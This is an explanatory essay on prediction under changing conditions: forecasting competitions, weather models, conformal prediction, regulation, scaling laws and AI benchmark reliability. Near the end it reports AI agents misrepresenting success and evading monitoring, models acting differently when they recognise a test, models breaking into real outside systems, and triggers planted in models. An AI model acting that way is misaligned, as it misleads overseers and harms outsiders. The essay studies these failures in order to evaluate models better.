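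On this account, the method applies nearly the same rule whatever the 12 months contain, and that rule happened to suit the history of the US market. Nagel tested this on artificial data in which rises tended to be followed by falls. A method that learned from its data should have bet against momentum, but this one still followed it and performed badly.

Kelly and Malamud have defended their conclusion in a follow-up paper, and Nagel's objection does not refute their theorem. But the theorem describes what happens as data and parameters grow together, so it is little help in judging whether a model learned anything from 12 months of data. In an earlier version of the paper, Malamud and colleagues attributed much of the gain to the models' ability to predict recessions. That may be compatible with Nagel's account, because a rule that cuts its bets after the market falls and in turbulent times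 would often reduce its holdings around a recession. His artificial data are strong evidence against the 12-month version, but they do not show that complicated models fail in finance generally.

A longer training period gives a complex model more to learn from, but it also includes more data from conditions that no longer hold. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) is named after this problem. Simple regressions face it too, although they need less data.

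### The M4 and M5 competitions

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised a series of competitions in which entrants predict how thousands of series of numbers will continue. The organisers keep back the latest values and score the forecasts on them. The traditional entries are simple formulas rather than theories of what causes the numbers. Exponential smoothing, for example, repeatedly updates an estimate of a series' current level:

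new level = α × latest value + (1 − α) × old level

with further terms for trend and season. The competitions therefore test whether a little built-in structure does better than a flexible model that has to learn everything.

The M4 forecasting competition, held in 2018, used 100,000 series from business, economics and other fields. None of the six pure machine-learning entries beat a plain average of three smoothing formulas, and only one beat a forecast that repeated the last value with a seasonal adjustment. Slawek Smyl, an engineer at Uber, won with a hybrid that used smoothing formulas to estimate each series' level and seasonal pattern, and a neural network trained on many series at once to predict the rest. It was nearly 10% more accurate than the average of the three formulas.

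In M5, two years later, learned models won clearly. Entrants had to forecast 28 days of Walmart sales, from single products in single stores up to the company's total. The winning entry averaged several boosted-tree models and had an error 22% lower than the best traditional benchmark, again exponential smoothing. For single products in single stores, the gain was only about 3%. It was also easy to build a learned model that forecast poorly, since only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat that benchmark.

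Differences in the data probably explain much of the reversal. M5's series came from one retailer, covered the same dates, and included prices and holidays, so a model could learn from one product how another would sell. M4's series were mostly unrelated, and many were short. Neither result is strong evidence about abrupt change, because most forecasts covered a short period directly after the training data.

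### Combining theory and learning

A combination of models can be useful even if it leaves out the best single model. If two forecasts have equally large typical errors, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the forecasts reduces the typical error by 13%. Physics-based and learned weather models make partly different mistakes, so they are good candidates for averaging.

Alet and colleagues took the US National Hurricane Center's consensus forecasts, which are plain averages of several models, and combined each with the learned model WeatherNext Cyclones in a weighted average. They chose the weights using storms from 2022. The combination reduced the error in storm position by 28% on average and the error in wind speed by 6%. The consensus was still better than WeatherNext Cyclones alone at forecasting wind speed several days ahead, so the physics-based models contributed something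 the learned model lacked.

Building physics into a learned model has had less clear benefits. NeuralGCM, a model from Google, solves equations for the large-scale flow of air and uses a neural network for the smaller processes. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) found that it simulated storms outside the tropics about as well as physics-based climate models. But its results were noticeably better when the test included storms from its training years, so it still depended on its training data despite the equations. *WP-MIP* (2026), a project to compare physics-based, learned and hybrid weather models, should provide better evidence, although it covers only one year and will include few rare events.

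Even purely learned weather models rely on physics. Their training data are reconstructions made with a physics-based model, and most need another such model to estimate the current state of the atmosphere before forecasting. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) concludes that AI "shifts, rather than removes, the need for dynamical modeling." If weather centres stopped maintaining their physics-based models, the learned ones would get worse too.

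Theory has the clearest advantage when the new conditions resemble nothing in the training data and the theory is right about what stays the same. The experiment that removed strong storms from the training data is the best evidence that a learned model can fail in such conditions. These conditions are rarer than they may seem, because an event that is new in one place has often happened elsewhere, and a learned model may have trained on it. For record heat, the newest learned ensembles have mostly outperformed physics-based models. In finance, no theory was good enough to compare with learned models.

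## Guarantees that can be given for a black box

Where no good theory exists, people often have to rely on a black box, a predictor whose outputs they can observe but whose workings they cannot explain. Hoeffding's inequality gives them a margin of error for its average performance. They may also want each prediction to come with a range of answers that will contain the right one, say, 90% of the time. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, produces such a range from any predictor's output.

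### The 90th smallest error

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how many days a new patient will stay. Split conformal prediction, the simplest version of the method, requires some past patients whose data was not used to build the model. Say the hospital has 99 of these calibration cases and wants its predicted ranges to contain the actual length of stay 90% of the time.

It first gives each calibration patient a score for how far the prediction missed:

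s_i = |y_i − f(x_i)|

It then sorts the scores and takes the kth smallest as its threshold, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Here n is the number of calibration cases and α is the share of misses the hospital will accept. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 3 days. For each new patient, the hospital returns every answer that would have a score of 3 days or less, so if the model predicts 5 days, the range is 2 to 8 days.

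This works because of how the new patient's score ranks among the 99 calibration scores. If nothing distinguishes the new patient from the others in advance, their score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ordered from lowest to highest. The range misses the true answer only if the new score is larger than at least 90 of the others, which puts it in one of the last ten positions and has a chance of 10 in 100. Ties can only make a miss less likely, so the coverage (the chance that the range contains the true answer) is at least 90%.

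The proof assumes only that all orderings of the 100 patients were equally likely, which statisticians call exchangeability. This is slightly weaker than the i.i.d. assumption. If the hospital draws 100 patients at random from a list of 1,000 without picking anyone twice, those 100 patients are exchangeable but not independent. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the theorem for any way of scoring errors.

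The proof uses the model only as a fixed rule that assigns each patient a number. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) states that coverage depends on the exchangeability of the scores and "not on the correctness of the predictive model itself." But the model must treat all 100 patients alike. If its developers had fitted it to the calibration patients, its errors on them would be unusually small, and the new patient would no longer be equally likely to land in any position.

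A bad model gets the same guarantee but gives wider ranges. If a predictor answers "5 days" for everyone, its 90th smallest error might be 9 days, and every patient's range would be 0 to 14 days. That range is right 90% of the time but too wide to help plan a ward. With a good model, the guarantee can require only slightly wider ranges. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) cites a proof that in some settings, as data accumulate, the ranges become no wider than the best possible ones.

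The method also works when the answer is a category. The score can then be 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. If the threshold is 0.8, the program returns every answer with a predicted probability of at least 20%. For a patient with a 15% predicted chance of readmission, it would return "no", and for one with a 30% chance, it would return "yes or no". Because readmission is hard to predict, a hospital that required high coverage would often get "yes or no".

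### Coverage is an average

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that the guarantee is an average over possible sets of calibration cases as well as possible new patients. A hospital calibrates only once, so its own coverage may fall below 90%. With 99 calibration cases, coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%. With 999 cases, this falls to about 1 point.

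A more serious limitation is that the guarantee holds only on average over patients. Suppose four-fifths of the patients are under 75, and a range of ±3 days covers 95% of them but only 70% of the older ones. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, as promised, but the range is wrong for 30% of the older patients, whose stays are the hardest to plan.

One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) lists as Mondrian conformal prediction. Each group then gets its own threshold and its own 90% guarantee. This works well for a few large groups, but each group needs its own calibration cases. If a group has fewer than nine, k is larger than n, and the only range with a 90% guarantee is one that contains every possible answer.

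The hospital could instead protect every group that makes up at least 5% of its patients, without naming the groups, by aiming for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, the ranges would still cover at least 90% of its patients. But this requires at least 199 calibration cases and ranges wide enough to include all but the most extreme errors.

Another approach is to train a second model to estimate the size of the first model's error for each patient, and to divide each score by that estimate. The ranges are then wider for patients who are hard to predict. Overall coverage is still at least 90% however bad the second model is, but 90% coverage is not guaranteed among the patients who are hard to predict.

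Ideally, a range would have a 90% chance of being right for each exact combination of inputs. No method can guarantee this without further assumptions and still be useful, because when the inputs are detailed, no calibration patient matches the new one exactly. Suppose one patient in a million has a certain combination of inputs. A sample of 99 would contain no such patient 99.99% of the time, so the program would almost always return the same range whether these patients stay for 5 days or for 50. To be safe in both cases, the range must include both 5 and 50 and, by the same argument, every other number. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) concludes that the only solution is to return every possible answer.

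If similar patients have similar stays, a method that relies on this can still give good ranges for nearly every patient. But the hospital then has to assume something about its patients, as the classical statistician did, and it can only partly check that assumption with the calibration data.

### Reweighting old cases

Exchangeability fails when the new patients come from a different source. If only the mix of inputs has changed, and the hospital knows how it has changed, the hospital can correct the threshold. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) credits this correction to Tibshirani and colleagues in 2019.

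Take the hospital whose share of older patients rose from a fifth to half after a care home opened. The range of ±3 days now covers 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5% of patients. To restore the coverage, the hospital gives each calibration patient a weight, which is how common their inputs are now divided by how common they were:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Older patients get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and younger ones 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so each older patient counts four times as much. The new threshold is the smallest score q at which

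(total weight of calibration patients with scores up to q) / (total weight of all calibration patients and the new one) ≥ 0.9

If all the weights are 1, the result is again the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. In the example, the large errors of the older patients count for more, so the ranges widen enough to cover about 90% of the new mix of patients.

The correction loses some precision. If 20 of the 99 calibration patients are older, the weighted sample is about as informative as 63 equally weighted patients. The weights also have to be right. With two age groups, the hospital can calculate them by counting patients, but with fifty measurements it has to estimate them with another model, and the guarantee then depends on how accurate those estimates are. As with test results, reweighting cannot help with kinds of patient missing from the old data, or with concept drift.

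### Adjusting after each miss

When a hospital cannot describe how conditions are changing, it can still react to its mistakes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed changing the target after every case:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the miss rate the hospital wants, α_t is the program's target miss rate for case t, and err_t is 1 if the range missed and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how much each result changes the target. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the target from 10% to 5.5%, so the next range is wider. A correct range raises it from 10% to 10.5%, so the next range is slightly narrower, and nine correct ranges cancel out one miss.

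After three misses in a row, the target falls to −3.5%. When the target is below zero, the program returns every possible answer, which cannot miss, so the target then rises. If the target goes above 100%, the program returns nothing, which always misses, so the target falls again. The target therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

This is enough to prove the guarantee. Adding up the changes over T cases gives

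α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ(αT − number of misses)

and dividing by γT shows that the share of misses differs from α by |α_{T+1} − α_1| / (γT). In the example, the target starts at 0.1 and can never move by more than 0.95, so the difference is at most 19/T. After 1,000 cases, the program has missed between 8.1% and 11.9% of the time. This is true of any sequence of cases, even one that an enemy chose to defeat it.

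A guarantee that assumes nothing about the data is weaker than it looks. A program that returned every possible answer for nine patients out of ten and nothing for the tenth would also miss exactly 10% of the time. The ranges can also fail for many patients in a row after an abrupt change, as long as the program makes up for it later. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up by Gibbs and Candès, gives bounds over shorter periods. Their earlier bounds of that kind required the size of the shift to be known and the model never to be refitted, among other conditions that they now consider unrealistic.

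If the step size is fixed, the program also never settles on a threshold, because it keeps reacting to chance misses even when nothing has changed. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* describes versions with steps that shrink over time, which keep the long-run guarantee and settle on the right threshold if the data are i.i.d. But once the steps are small, the program reacts slowly if conditions change.

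All these versions need the true outcomes. A weather service learns them within hours, but a hospital predicting readmission has to wait 30 days, so it would adjust today's ranges using errors in predictions from a month earlier. It would also never learn about patients who went to a different hospital.

### Correcting a large set of predictions with a small sample

People often want to know a quantity for a whole population rather than the answer for one case. Suppose a hospital wants to count the discharges that involved a fall on the ward. Falls are recorded only in the doctors' notes. A language model can read 10,000 sets of notes overnight, but nobody knows how accurate it is. Nurses are reliable but have time to review only 400.

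Prediction-powered inference combines the two. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues show how to get valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the model that supplies the predictions. For a mean, the estimate is, as *PERRY* (2025) writes it out,

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X_j) + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f(X_i))

where the first sum runs over the N cases with predictions only and the second over the n cases that people have checked. The first term is the model's own answer, and the second is its average error on the checked cases. If the model tends to overestimate, the second term is negative and cancels the excess.

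Suppose the language model flags a fall in 18% of the 10,000 sets of notes. In the 400 sets that the nurses reviewed, it flagged 76 falls and the nurses found 60, because it raised 20 false alarms and missed 4 real falls. Its average error is (60 − 76)/400, or −4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 18% − 4% = 14%.

The variance of the estimate is the variance of the predictions divided by N, plus the variance of the errors divided by n. Here that gives a standard error of 1.3 points.

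| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 18% | 17.2% to 18.8% |
| 400 reviewed notes alone | 15% | 11.5% to 18.5% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 14% | 11.5% to 16.5% |

The interval from the language model alone is very narrow, but it does not account for the model's errors and probably misses the true value. Combining the two sources gives an interval as narrow as the nurses alone would have obtained by reviewing about 790 sets of notes.

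The model narrows the interval because its errors vary less than the outcomes do. If it had reported falls by coin toss, the interval would still be valid, but it would extend 6.1 points each way, compared with 3.5 from the nurses' sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by using the data to decide how much weight to give the predictions. If the model is useless, the weight is close to zero and the result is about the same as from the nurses' sample alone.

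The 400 notes have to meet the same conditions as the cases in a held-out test, so the nurses cannot review only the ones that look interesting. The interval also relies on the sum of many errors having a distribution close to normal, so a few dozen reviews would be too few to estimate the rate of something as rare as a fatal fall.

### Two models that no such test can separate

These methods all rely on a model's performance on a sample of cases. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves that a safe model and a dangerous one can perform identically on such a sample. For example, a sensor that switches on only in emergencies may read zero in every case available for testing. If one model ignores the sensor and another gives it a large weight, their predictions agree on every test case, so their accuracy and conformal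 coverage are the same. Once the sensor switches on, the second model's predictions can be badly wrong.

The same thing can happen if somebody has planted a trigger in a model. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting this kind of failure before release requires access to the model's internal structure, such as its weights. A hospital that rents a model over the internet will not have that access.

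The theorem is correct, but that conclusion goes further than the proof, which considers only tests on cases drawn from the original source. Anyone who can query the model could make up cases in which the sensor is on and compare the answers, without seeing the weights. D'Amour and colleagues recommended such tests. But someone has to think of testing the sensor, and when there are thousands of inputs, looking inside the model may be an easier way to find it.

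### What the FDA accepts

Regulators must decide what evidence is enough before these problems are solved. By June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 medical devices that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market because the FDA found them "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, based partly on performance tests.

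Under US law, software that advises doctors can fall outside the FDA's authority if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A black box is unlikely to meet that condition, so its maker will usually have to convince the FDA with evidence of how well it performs.

The FDA traditionally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same. This is awkward for learned models, because the obvious response to a change in the patient population is to refit the model, and a significant change normally requires a new application. Since 2022, the law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

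The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan list the intended changes, describe how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a manufacturer could, for example, use a plan to retrain a patient monitor to raise fewer false alarms, but not to make it predict something new. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may be breaking the law.

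In the December 2024 edition of its guidance, the FDA recommends that manufacturers keep test data separate from training and tuning data and, before testing a new version, set the standard it must meet. They should compare the new version with both the original device and the latest one. If it fails and they cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, they should record the result and not release the change. The FDA also suggests that manufacturers who intend to reuse test data explain how they will avoid learning too much about it, the problem Thresholdout addresses.

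Tests before release cannot cover later changes, so monitoring matters at least as much. The University of Michigan's results for the sepsis model suggest how much a hospital can miss without it. Brown and Szewczyk report that a plan should set out how the manufacturer will watch for drift and for worse performance in particular groups of patients, and when it will go back to an earlier version. The rules for monitoring in general are less settled. The FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life in January 2025, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the coming year. The Congressional Research Service describes a continuing dispute over whether the FDA needs new legal powers to oversee devices after release.

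### Evidence of generalisation in aviation

Aviation authorities' standards for software rely on engineers writing down what a program must do and then checking the program against those requirements. Nobody can write a requirement for each weight in a neural network. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the existing standards are therefore insufficient for systems developed from data.

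The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing an approach it calls learning assurance, in which the applicant provides evidence about the data and the training process as well as the finished model. This includes evidence that the model will generalise. EASA commissioned a two-year research project from Airbus Protect and two partners to find practical ways of meeting its guidance. The project's three main subjects included "generalisation guarantee" and whether the data represent the conditions of use.

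A held-out test can provide some of this evidence, but aviation may need far lower error rates than a hospital does. If a system makes no errors in n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that a landing aid misreads the runway less than once in a million approaches, its developer would need about three million error-free approaches in a representative mixture of weather, airports and lighting. Bounds computed from training data are usually even looser. Evidence of generalisation is therefore not enough for a system like this, and a second system or a pilot has to catch some of its mistakes.

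EASA's rules are not yet final. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released a proposed third issue of its technical guidance, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and to more advanced automation, including operations without the human user present.

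## Large AI models: fitted scaling laws, and tests that do not sample the use

Developers of large AI models have to decide whether to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run before there is a model to test. They have no theory that predicts how good the model will be, so they train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to the size of the planned model.

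### Extending a curve from small runs

The curve usually relates a language model's loss on held-out text to the amount of computing used in training:

L(C) = E + a·C^(−b)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, E is the loss that would remain however much computing the developer used, and a and b are positive constants. Researchers call this formula a scaling law. Each time C grows tenfold, the part of the loss above E shrinks by the same percentage.

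Suppose a developer trains three small models, each with a hundred times as much computing as the one before, and gets losses of 3.3, 2.5 and 2.1 nats per token. The first hundredfold increase lowered the loss by 0.8 and the second by 0.4. If the scaling law holds, each further hundredfold increase will lower the loss by half as much as the previous one.

| Operations | Loss | Loss if the second run had come out at 2.52 |
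|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| 10^20 | 2.50 | 2.52 |
| 10^22 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 10^24 (predicted) | 1.90 | 1.87 |
| 10^26 (predicted) | 1.80 | 1.75 |
| Unlimited (predicted) | 1.70 | 1.61 |

An error of 0.02 in one run changes the next prediction by about 0.03 and the predicted floor by 0.09, so the curve is a better guide to the next model than to later ones.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues made the method popular with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it had used it to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power.

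It has also misled people. The 2020 curves implied that a developer with ten times the computing should build a model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the two should grow at about the same rate. For N weights and D tokens, they fitted

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

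The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens of training text. It gives 1.94 for a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, which needs roughly the same amount of computing. DeepMind trained that model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher. But the fit was less precise than its published margins of error suggested. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the curve and got different constants. They calculated that margins as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

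Some researchers hope to derive such curves from a "learning mechanics", but for now developers have to measure the constants, which are specific to a training recipe. Better data or a better network design moves the whole curve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public recipes and data sets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the computing needed for a given benchmark performance by a factor of 12.0, and newer model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

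Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, and the factors could differ at a larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A design might save very little computing in a run of 10^20 operations but make a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A developer who tried it only in small runs would underestimate its benefit and might drop it.

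### The break in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the losses of 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out data from OpenAI's own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use this loss, also called log-perplexity, to compare their progress and set shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40%, and then to 47%.

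Most of the recent improvement came suddenly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the loss would have taken almost seven years to fall from GPT-4's level to 0.76. METR now puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

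A standard scaling law predicts that improvement will slow. With the constants in the table above, a developer who increases computing tenfold every year reduces the part of the loss above the floor by 29% a year, so each year's improvement is 29% smaller than the last.

This does not prove that the law failed. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests a mundane explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up its basic training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and extra computing at once. In the table, a developer who stays at 10^22 operations for two years and then moves to 10^24 has a loss of 2.1 for two years, then 1.9. A graph of loss by date would show a sharp break, although both models lie on the same scaling curve.

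The measurement may also have exaggerated the break. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the held-out data set is small, and that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the record understates the progress made before 2026.

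Another doubt, raised by the philosopher Toby Ord, is that newer models train on more code and so may have improved mainly on code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov checked this on models with public weights and found that their losses on code, web text and other material were strongly correlated. Anthropic's losses, measured on different data, also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Both findings make it less likely that the break is only an artefact of OpenAI's test.

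Outsiders cannot tell whether the scaling law itself broke down unless they know how much computing each model used. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for a graph that shows this. The cruder forecast, made by extending a recent trend through time, clearly failed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls headlines announcing that scaling was dead. The disappointing release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm them, but a year later the loss was falling faster than ever.

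In the flu and sepsis examples, the predictors did worse than expected, whereas here the models got better at prediction than the trend implied. This benefits a company that has invested heavily in chips, but an error in this direction can still be dangerous. Anyone who had used the earlier trend to estimate how long they had to prepare safeguards would have greatly overestimated the time available.

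### From loss to ability

A developer who could forecast the loss perfectly would still not know what the model will be able to do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that the loss is measured before that stage.

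Improvements in loss and capability have also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* chose between trend lines by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. Three of its four measures of capability sped up around when developers introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in that period. Techkoll reports that two broad indices of capability showed no corresponding change in trend when the loss began to fall quickly in 2026. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output, which the loss does not measure.

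This matters for Pachocki's proposal, in the same post, that developers agree on limits for the loss and not cross one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Ivanov estimated from 19 public reasoning models that capability rises by 6.9 points a year even if the loss stays the same, compared with 13.3 points for the best public models overall. If that carries over to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the rate of progress. It would also be hard to know where to set the limits. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's graph, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, but that forecast extends another fitted relation whose cause nobody knows.

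### Tests without a population

Once a model exists, a held-out test can measure its error rate precisely for the population that supplied the test cases. For a hospital's readmission tool, that population is the hospital's discharges. Nobody can list everything people will ask a general-purpose model to do, and the list would change as soon as a better model came out, so somebody has to choose the benchmark questions. At best, the margin of error applies to the model's performance on more questions chosen in the same way.

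The difference can be large even within a single kind of work. A model passes SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, if its change to a program satisfies automatic tests. METR's *Notes* (2026) report that the programs' maintainers would reject about half of the passing changes made by recent models. Like Epic's billing codes, passing the tests is easier to record than the outcome people care about.

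Researchers can sample real use instead. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions in which people had AI agents write software. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. If the sessions were independent draws from all such work, the margin of error on each figure would be about 0.3 percentage points. But they came from one public collection and from the research group's own work, so other users might see quite different rates. Researchers also can't do this kind of study until people are using the model.

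### Leaked questions

The web text that large models train on includes many benchmark questions and their answers. Suppose a model can answer 70% of new questions, but a fifth of the test questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. Its score will be

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%

A rival that has seen none of the questions and can answer 73% of new ones will rank below it. Using more questions would narrow the margin of error but would not reduce the 6-point bias.

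To measure the effect, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8k, a popular public set. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), they found that some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems, while many of the best models did about equally well on both sets. Models that were better at predicting the text of the old problems tended to lose more accuracy. This uneven loss is much better evidence of leakage than the results on the rebuilt ImageNet test, where every model lost accuracy, which suggested that the new pictures were harder.

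The problem persisted despite the best models' good results in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of its tasks in training (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

New or secret questions make it less likely that a model has trained on the test. Ivanov used only text written after the models' training data ended, and OpenAI's code is probably hard for outsiders to train on. But a secret test is still a selection of cases, which may not be typical. For example, OpenAI's programmers may write quite different code from everyone else.

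### Tests that a model can recognise

A readmission tool receives the same kind of record in a test as on the ward. But a language model receives a description of a situation, and an artificial one often contains clues that it is a test, such as a company that seems made up or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to cheat. Researchers call the ability to pick up on these clues evaluation awareness.

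Models' awareness of being tested is becoming more common. According to METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability, and recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. Anthropic looked for the effect of this awareness on behaviour, using tools that read a model's internal activity and an AI judge that rated each transcript. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the judge connected awareness of being tested with a particular choice in 43% of test transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

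When a model can recognize tests, the total variation distance also sets a weaker limit on the gap between the test result and the result in use. For any method of telling tests from real tasks, the distance is at least the share of tests it identifies minus the share of real tasks it mistakes for tests. If a model identifies 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, the distance is at least 0.7. A 1% failure rate in the tests is then compatible with a 71% failure rate in use, unless we know something more about the model.

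Researchers can measure how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by changing the clue and keeping the task the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a test that tempted models to use a forbidden shortcut and added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The sizes of these effects are tentative because peralice did the work in a few days and changed one line in one environment.

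OpenAI found an error in the other direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), all six models handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Merely telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Describing the test's purpose did, and correct and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line described roughly what the benchmark measured.

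When a model recognises a test, its score can make it look better or worse than it is, so a developer cannot correct the score by subtracting a standard amount. Rates of this kind change from one model to the next, as they did between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so a correction that suited an earlier model may be useless for a later one.

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four security exercises in which Anthropic's models broke into outsiders' real systems. The instructions described the models' environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real and continued with the task. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned and reckless, but found no attempt at concealment.

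The claim that everything was simulated had presumably been true in most earlier exercises. If so, a model that relied on it would have scored well, like the skin cancer network that relied on surgical ink. Under Anthropic's written principles for its models, which cheema quotes, a model should behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. If a model behaved that way, it wouldn't matter how many tests it recognised, and these exercises would probably have stopped much earlier.

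### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies still have to decide from imperfect tests whether a model is safe to use. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low as of July. METR reviewed that conclusion in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call the review relatively lightweight and say it was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

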